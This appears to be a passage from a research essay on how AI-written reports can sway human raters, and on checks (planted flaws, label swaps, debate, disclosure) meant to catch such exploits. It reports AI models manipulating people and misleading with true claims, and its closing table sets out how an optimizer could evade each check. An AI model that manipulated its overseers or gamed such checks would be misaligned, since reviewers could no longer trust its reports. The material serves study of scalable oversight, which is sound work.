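People who find a longer list of facts more persuasive may be responding sensibly to evidence, without any bias. In the 2025 experiments, 81 percent of the models' claims were rated as accurate, so it was reasonable to assume that most of them were true. Suppose each supporting claim is 1.05 times as likely to turn up when a position is right as when it is wrong, and that the claims are independent. Someone who starts out 50 percent confident in the position should then be 64 percent confident after 12 claims and 86 percent after 37.

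This account explains several of the results. Facts worked better than moral reframing, as we would expect if people were looking for evidence. Made-up claims were no more persuasive than others, which fits if listeners couldn't tell them apart. Mikell and Powell make a similar case for familiarity. If a statement sounds familiar, somebody has probably said it before, and people generally try to say true things.

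However, the calculation works only if claims are more common when a position is right. A human debater has to find, remember and type each fact, so a long list suggests that many supporting facts exist. A language model can easily produce dozens of plausible claims. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned their models positions from a list balanced between left and right, and the models argued for whichever position they were given. If a model can produce 37 claims for either side, the ratio of 1.05 drops to 1, just as it does for a local voice that appears in every memo.

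The assumption about accuracy can also become outdated. A reader who expects about four claims in five to be true will trust GPT-4o too much when its information prompt has lowered the share of true claims to 62 percent.

The sensible reading therefore seems right about how people reason, but it doesn't make their verdicts safe. It does mean that a large number of claims isn't an exploit in itself. If all 37 claims in the memo are true and relevant, the memo may well be better than one with 12. The number becomes an exploit when it leads raters to give approval that the truth of the claims wouldn't justify, and raters who can't check the claims may not be able to tell when that happens.

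### The same argument, reworded for the same people

Neither set of conversation experiments reworded an argument and gave it to the same people again, which is the most important gap in this evidence. The results do show that the effect doesn't depend on one particular phrase, because the models wrote new replies in each conversation and covered hundreds of issues. But averages across conversations can hide arguments that work in one wording and fail in another. The closest evidence about rewording is the 16 estimates that Ye and colleagues collected, and those concern repeated statements rather than whole arguments.

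The follow-up surveys don't fill this gap. In the 2026 experiments, the effect of talking to AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. People answered the later survey without seeing the arguments again, whereas a rater in an invariance check rereads the memo each time. The claims might persuade the rater again, or the rater might have heard good replies to them in the meantime.

It is also uncertain how well the results apply to raters. The participants gave their own opinions about politics, and their task was to have a conversation rather than find errors. A rater judging a memo might be more suspicious of 37 claims in a row, especially with an hour to spend and a way to look things up.

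No one optimized for robustness either. The reward model in the 2025 experiments selected replies for their predicted effect in a single conversation. In a closer test, researchers would train an optimizer to win approval across several paraphrases of a memo, then show new paraphrases to the same raters weeks apart. They could also give other raters matching versions with fewer claims, to measure how much of the approval came from the number of claims.

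## Checks that could catch what invariance misses

Giving some raters a version of the memo with fewer claims would change the memo's content, so it would not be an invariance check. Several other checks also change something that a faithful paraphrase preserves, and a hypothetical case can show what each would catch.

Suppose a company wants to release a new AI model. An AI system writes the safety report, and security engineers decide whether to approve it. The report begins, "Anyone who has broken into systems for a living will see how hard we attacked this model." The model did resist the attacks, but none lasted longer than ten minutes, and customers will leave it working alone for days. An appendix gives the length of the attacks without comment. Out of every 100 engineers, 80 approve the report, however it is reworded or reordered and whatever day they read it. Without the first sentence,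 only 50 would.

### Planting a flaw

To run a sensitivity check, the company gives other engineers a copy of the report with a serious flaw added, such as a note that the attackers used last year's model. The table shows two possible results, in approvals per 100 engineers.

| | With the first sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 80 | 50 |
| Flawed copy, if the sentence makes engineers careless | 74 | 20 |
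| Flawed copy, if the sentence only adds goodwill | 50 | 20 |

If the sentence makes engineers careless, the flaw lowers the report's approvals by only 6, which is a clear warning. If the sentence only adds goodwill, the flaw lowers approvals by 30 and the engineers seem to be reading carefully, even though the sentence still adds 30 approvals to both the original and the flawed copy. A sensitivity check can therefore miss an exploit that adds a fixed amount to every verdict, just as an invariance check can.

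Writing believable flaws also takes work. Dev and colleagues used a language model to alter 16 records of AI agents at work so that each agent broke a rule. People had to correct 14 of them. Three of the four model judges then caught 14 violations each, and the fourth, Claude Opus 4.5, caught 11.

Developers can build the same idea into training. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, had a language model list the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrite answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time. These pairs taught a reward model to respond to quality. To teach it to ignore everything else, the researchers attached two answers to an unrelated question and labeled them a tie, since neither answered it. If R is the reward and σ the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, training pushes

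σ(R(better) − R(worse)) towards 1, and σ(R(A) − R(B)) towards ½ for a tie.

The second target is met only when both answers get the same score.

On a standard set of answer pairs, the best of these reward models picked the better answer 87.8 percent of the time, compared with 81.2 percent after ordinary training. It also did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of harmless change, such as paraphrases and added irrelevant text, although its training had not included them. Training on quality-changing edits alone worked less well than training on both kinds of pair. In best-of-N sampling, GPT-4 preferred the new reward model's choice about twice as often as the ordinary one's, at every pool size from 4 to 32.

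The gains were largest on safety and reasoning questions. On difficult chat questions, an earlier method did better in three of six comparisons. The approach also depends on the language model's list of good qualities. If the list included a confident professional tone, training would reward sentences like the one that opens the safety report.

The tie check might work on people too. The company could show its engineers two reports about unrelated products and ask which one better supports releasing the new model. Neither does, so if the engineers tend to pick the one that appeals to their profession, the evidence can't explain their choice.

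### Swapping the label or the stakes

The company can test the first sentence by changing whom it flatters. A random half of the engineers would read, "Anyone who has run drug trials for a living will see how hard we attacked this model." If approval drops from 80 to 55 percent, the engineers were responding to the mention of their own profession. Cohen's experiments used this design, putting different party labels on the same welfare plan.

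As with the memo's appeal to local people, both versions should describe the author's background in the same way. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 80 to 65 percent, the company needs about 140 engineers for each version. It can use fewer if each engineer reviews many reports and a coin toss decides each report's label.

Another option is to keep the text the same and vary which conclusion the reader would prefer. Half of the engineers could be told that the model comes from their own division, and half that it comes from another. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much a reader's starting point can matter. In the experiment, people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, with help from an AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen answer.

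| | Adviser was right | Adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person already agreed with the adviser | 90% ended up agreeing | 81% ended up agreeing |
| Person disagreed at first | 75% ended up agreeing | 51% ended up agreeing |

A wrong adviser did 30 points better with people who already agreed. Some of that gap probably reflects knowledge, because people who started with the right answer may have known more about the subject. Assigning the stakes at random, as in the example of the two divisions, would avoid this problem.

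A swap tests only the label someone thought to swap. If both versions of the safety report also praise readers for their careful work, the praise could raise approval of both equally, and the comparison wouldn't show it.

### Arguing the other side

The company could ask the same AI system to write a report against release. It might begin, "Anyone who has broken into systems for a living will see how little this testing proves." If 80 percent of one group approve release after reading the first report, and 80 percent of another group reject it after reading the second, neither result is much evidence of whether the model is safe.

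*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared both sides in this way in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a language model that argued either for or against it. A fact-checking model rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table gives the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the first three experiments.

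| Model and instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When GPT-4o wasn't required to be accurate, it was about as persuasive for the theories as against them. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the theories slightly stronger, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8. Although the averages don't show it, the truth had an advantage in producing large shifts, as 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory and only 7 percent did when it argued in favor.

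Requiring accuracy cut the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against it about the same. The drop was partly because GPT-4o failed to promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. But even when it followed the instruction, its effect was only 64 percent as large as the standard model's. This suggests that the company should require accuracy in both of its reports, since a difference between them would then be more informative about the evidence.

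A comparison between reports arguing opposite sides would still be hard to interpret, because one report can beat the other when the system was unwilling to argue one side properly. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues told newer models to promote theories and let them invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which used model judges, found a subtler version of this problem, in which debaters did better when they argued for what they already believed.

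As with the appeal to thrift, the wording can also favor one side. Security engineers who pride themselves on being hard to satisfy may prefer the report against release regardless of the test results.

### Telling raters what swayed them

People often stick to a choice after learning what steered it. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked university alumni and newspaper readers to fill in a hypothetical form about medical care at the end of life. The form already had an answer selected for each of five treatments, such as dialysis. These answers favored comfort on some forms and prolonging life on others.

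| When people learned about the preselected answers | Chose comfort, form favored comfort | Chose comfort, form favored longer life | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had not yet learned | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| Before filling in the form | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Afterwards, then chose again on a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

Everyone who was told about the preselected answers was also told that other people had the opposite ones, so nobody had reason to treat their own preselected answers as advice. Yet about two-thirds of the effect remained when people chose again on a blank form. So if the engineers stand by their approval after hearing that the first sentence swayed them, that doesn't show the sentence was harmless.

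What people are told seems to matter a lot. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages in favor of little-known policies. Some read that an AI model had written the message, some that a human expert had, and some read nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. Other results are mixed. A survey of the research, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI.

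From a label of this kind, readers learn who wrote the message but not how it persuades. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people that someone can instruct a language model to persuade, and that it may then present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings roughly halved the effect of a conversation with a model set up to change their minds. Also telling people which side the model would take did not make the warning significantly more effective.

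More detailed warnings may do better still. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a language model with a harmful hidden goal. Some used an interface that named the manipulative tactics in each reply and explained what goal they might serve, and their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the model's goal. In earlier interviews, people paid attention to short tags below each message and mostly ignored a detailed side panel, so the company should probably put its warning next to the sentence in question.

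Neither experiment gave the same warning to people talking to an honest adviser, so the warnings may have helped people discount bad arguments or made them discount everything. The company can tell which happened by also warning engineers about a version of the report without the first sentence. Suppose 20 of the 80 engineers who approved the original withdraw their approval, and so do 12 of the 50 who approved the plainer version. That is about a quarter of each group, so the warning has made engineers more skeptical in general and revealed little about the sentence.

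### Known answers and checked claims

The company could slip old safety reports into the engineers' pile, choosing ones about models whose later record shows whether they were safe. This measures validity directly, but an engineer who approves everything can score well if most of the old models were safe, as in the example of the 80 approvals.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which something close to this happened. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. They got 73 to 74 percent of the questions right, and would have got 75 percent by accepting every answer from GPT-4.

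The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, including people who could earn a $15 bonus for most of the questions they got right. Ten other people who never saw GPT-4's answers also got 73 percent right on average, and two of them beat everyone in the main experiment. The company should therefore score its engineers separately on the models that proved safe and those that didn't, and consider having them record a view before they read the safety report.

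A company can also use old cases to check whether an engineer is right more often when confident. In another experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people who had read a debate between two AI systems answered the question correctly 61 percent of the time. They gave 28 percent of their answers with at least 85 percent confidence, and 75 percent of those were right. A company that relied only on confident verdicts would have to settle most cases some other way.

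Checking each claim in the report would expose invented attacks or false results. In the conspiracy experiments, people who had heard a model argue for a theory later learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief in the theory then fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. The correction combined checking the claims with telling people they had been misled, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

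But a fact-checker would find nothing to correct in the safety report, because its claims are all true. The report misleads by stressing how hard the attackers tried and leaving readers to work out that ten minutes is too short. Costello and colleagues call this practice of misleading people with true statements "paltering", and they found that it works. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory still raised belief by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments, and by 5 points in the third, where the model had instructions to be accurate.

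Old cases have a similar gap. If no earlier model worked alone for days, the old reports can't be used to test whether engineers notice that attacks are too short for a model that does.

### An opposing advocate

A second AI system could read the safety report and argue against release. A good one would point out that nobody watched the model work for longer than ten minutes. This check has a major advantage over planting a flaw, because the company doesn't need to have thought of the weakness beforehand.

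Rahman and colleagues tested this approach on 68 people with strong prior beliefs, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and cited sources. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. People could ask questions in both kinds of session.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
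|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views, debate | 64% | 71% |
| Mainstream views, single adviser | 63% | 56% |
| Skeptical views, debate | 62% | 69% |
| Skeptical views, single adviser | 59% | 64% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. Among people with mainstream views, the single adviser turned a right answer into a wrong one in 23 percent of sessions, compared with 9 percent for debate. Among skeptics, the difference between debate and the single adviser could be due to chance.

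Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten topics in science and technology. Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, which is still not much better than chance, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Accuracy started below 50 percent partly because the researchers recruited about as many people with a false belief about the topic as with a true one. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight on confident ones, brought accuracy to 65 percent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

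The comparison with a single adviser is somewhat unfair, because real AI systems are usually right more than half the time. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered questions with help from a language model that was right 75 percent of the time. The half who first read arguments for both answers were right 73 percent of the time and the other half 69 percent, both below the model's own score, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The two-sided arguments did help on the questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. This may be the most important result for the safety report, since the company mainly worries about approving a report that is wrong.

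Replacing the engineers with model judges would save money, but debate doesn't reliably help model judges. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a much smaller model, from 72 to 48 percent. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, an outnumbered copy switched answers more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite tendency.

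The opponent can also use the exploit. If it writes that no real security engineer would sign off on this testing, the engineers may end up choosing between two appeals to their pride. An opponent built from the same model as the author may also overlook the same weakness, and then the debate won't address it.

### What each check has to assume

The checks differ in what the company has to know to use them. The table also shows how an AI system that searches for approval might get past each one.

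| Check | What the company must already know | How an optimizer could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | That the edit makes the case for release weaker | Make the usual planted flaws easy to spot and leave a different weakness in place |
| Swapped label | That the reader's profession has no bearing on safety | Appeal to something every reader values, such as careful work |
| Opposite side | Whether the system tried equally hard on both sides | Write a weak case for the other side |
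| Disclosure | Which part of the report swayed readers | Use an influence that readers are happy to defend |
| Known answers | How some earlier models turned out | Use the exploit only on new kinds of model |
| Checked claims | Where to look up each claim | Mislead with true claims |
| Opposing advocate | That the advocate can find and explain the flaw | Choose errors that the advocate also misses |

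Planting a flaw and swapping a label depend most directly on knowing what should matter. The company has to decide that attacking last year's model is a serious problem and that flattering security engineers is irrelevant. These judgments are easy here, but they would be harder if the report appealed to "engineers who have watched a model fail after three days", because those engineers may have noticed something important.

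The company can run the opposite-side check or hire an advocate before making these decisions, but it will have to make them when it interprets the results. If the engineers change their minds after a debate, somebody still has to decide whether the advocate found a real problem or was just more persuasive. Records of earlier releases could help, for example by showing whether models that won debates went on to cause fewer incidents, but they take years to build up.

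### When the checks become the target

Using all the checks together would make an exploit much harder to find. Suppose the company treats known answers and checked claims as a single check, making six in all, and each catches 60 percent of robust exploits independently of the others. An exploit then has a 0.4⁶, or about 0.4 percent, chance of passing all six. But an optimizer that tries 1,000 different exploits has a 98 percent chance of finding at least one that passes. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because the same engineers take part in most of the checks, and any weakness the engineers share will affect several checks at once.

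If the company rewards reports for passing the six checks, training will favor reports that exploit whatever the checks don't measure, just as the model became overconfident when developers penalized length. This is easier if the checks stay the same, because the model has less to learn. Dev and colleagues published their tests as open-source software, which helps developers compare judges but also shows anyone designing an optimizer exactly what the tests contain. Smith and colleagues' prototype interface looked for 17 named tactics, so a system trained against it could learn to use a tactic that isn't on the list.

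Training against a check doesn't always ruin it. The reward models trained on planted flaws and unrelated questions also resisted changes that were absent from their training. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which developers used debate for training. In one, the debaters got better at math problems but also learned to exploit the model that judged them. In the other, training through debate led to less exploitation than standard training on AI feedback. This is too little evidence to predict what would happen with human raters, and neither result concerns an exploit that survives rewording.

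The company can keep some checks out of training and use them only for the final decision. It can also write new flaws for each report and vary the labels it swaps. But even a check that no system trains on becomes less reliable if the company keeps submitting reports until one passes. If the check catches 90 percent of unsafe reports, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten unsafe reports will pass. Limiting the number of attempts would help, as would finding out why each report failed before writing another.
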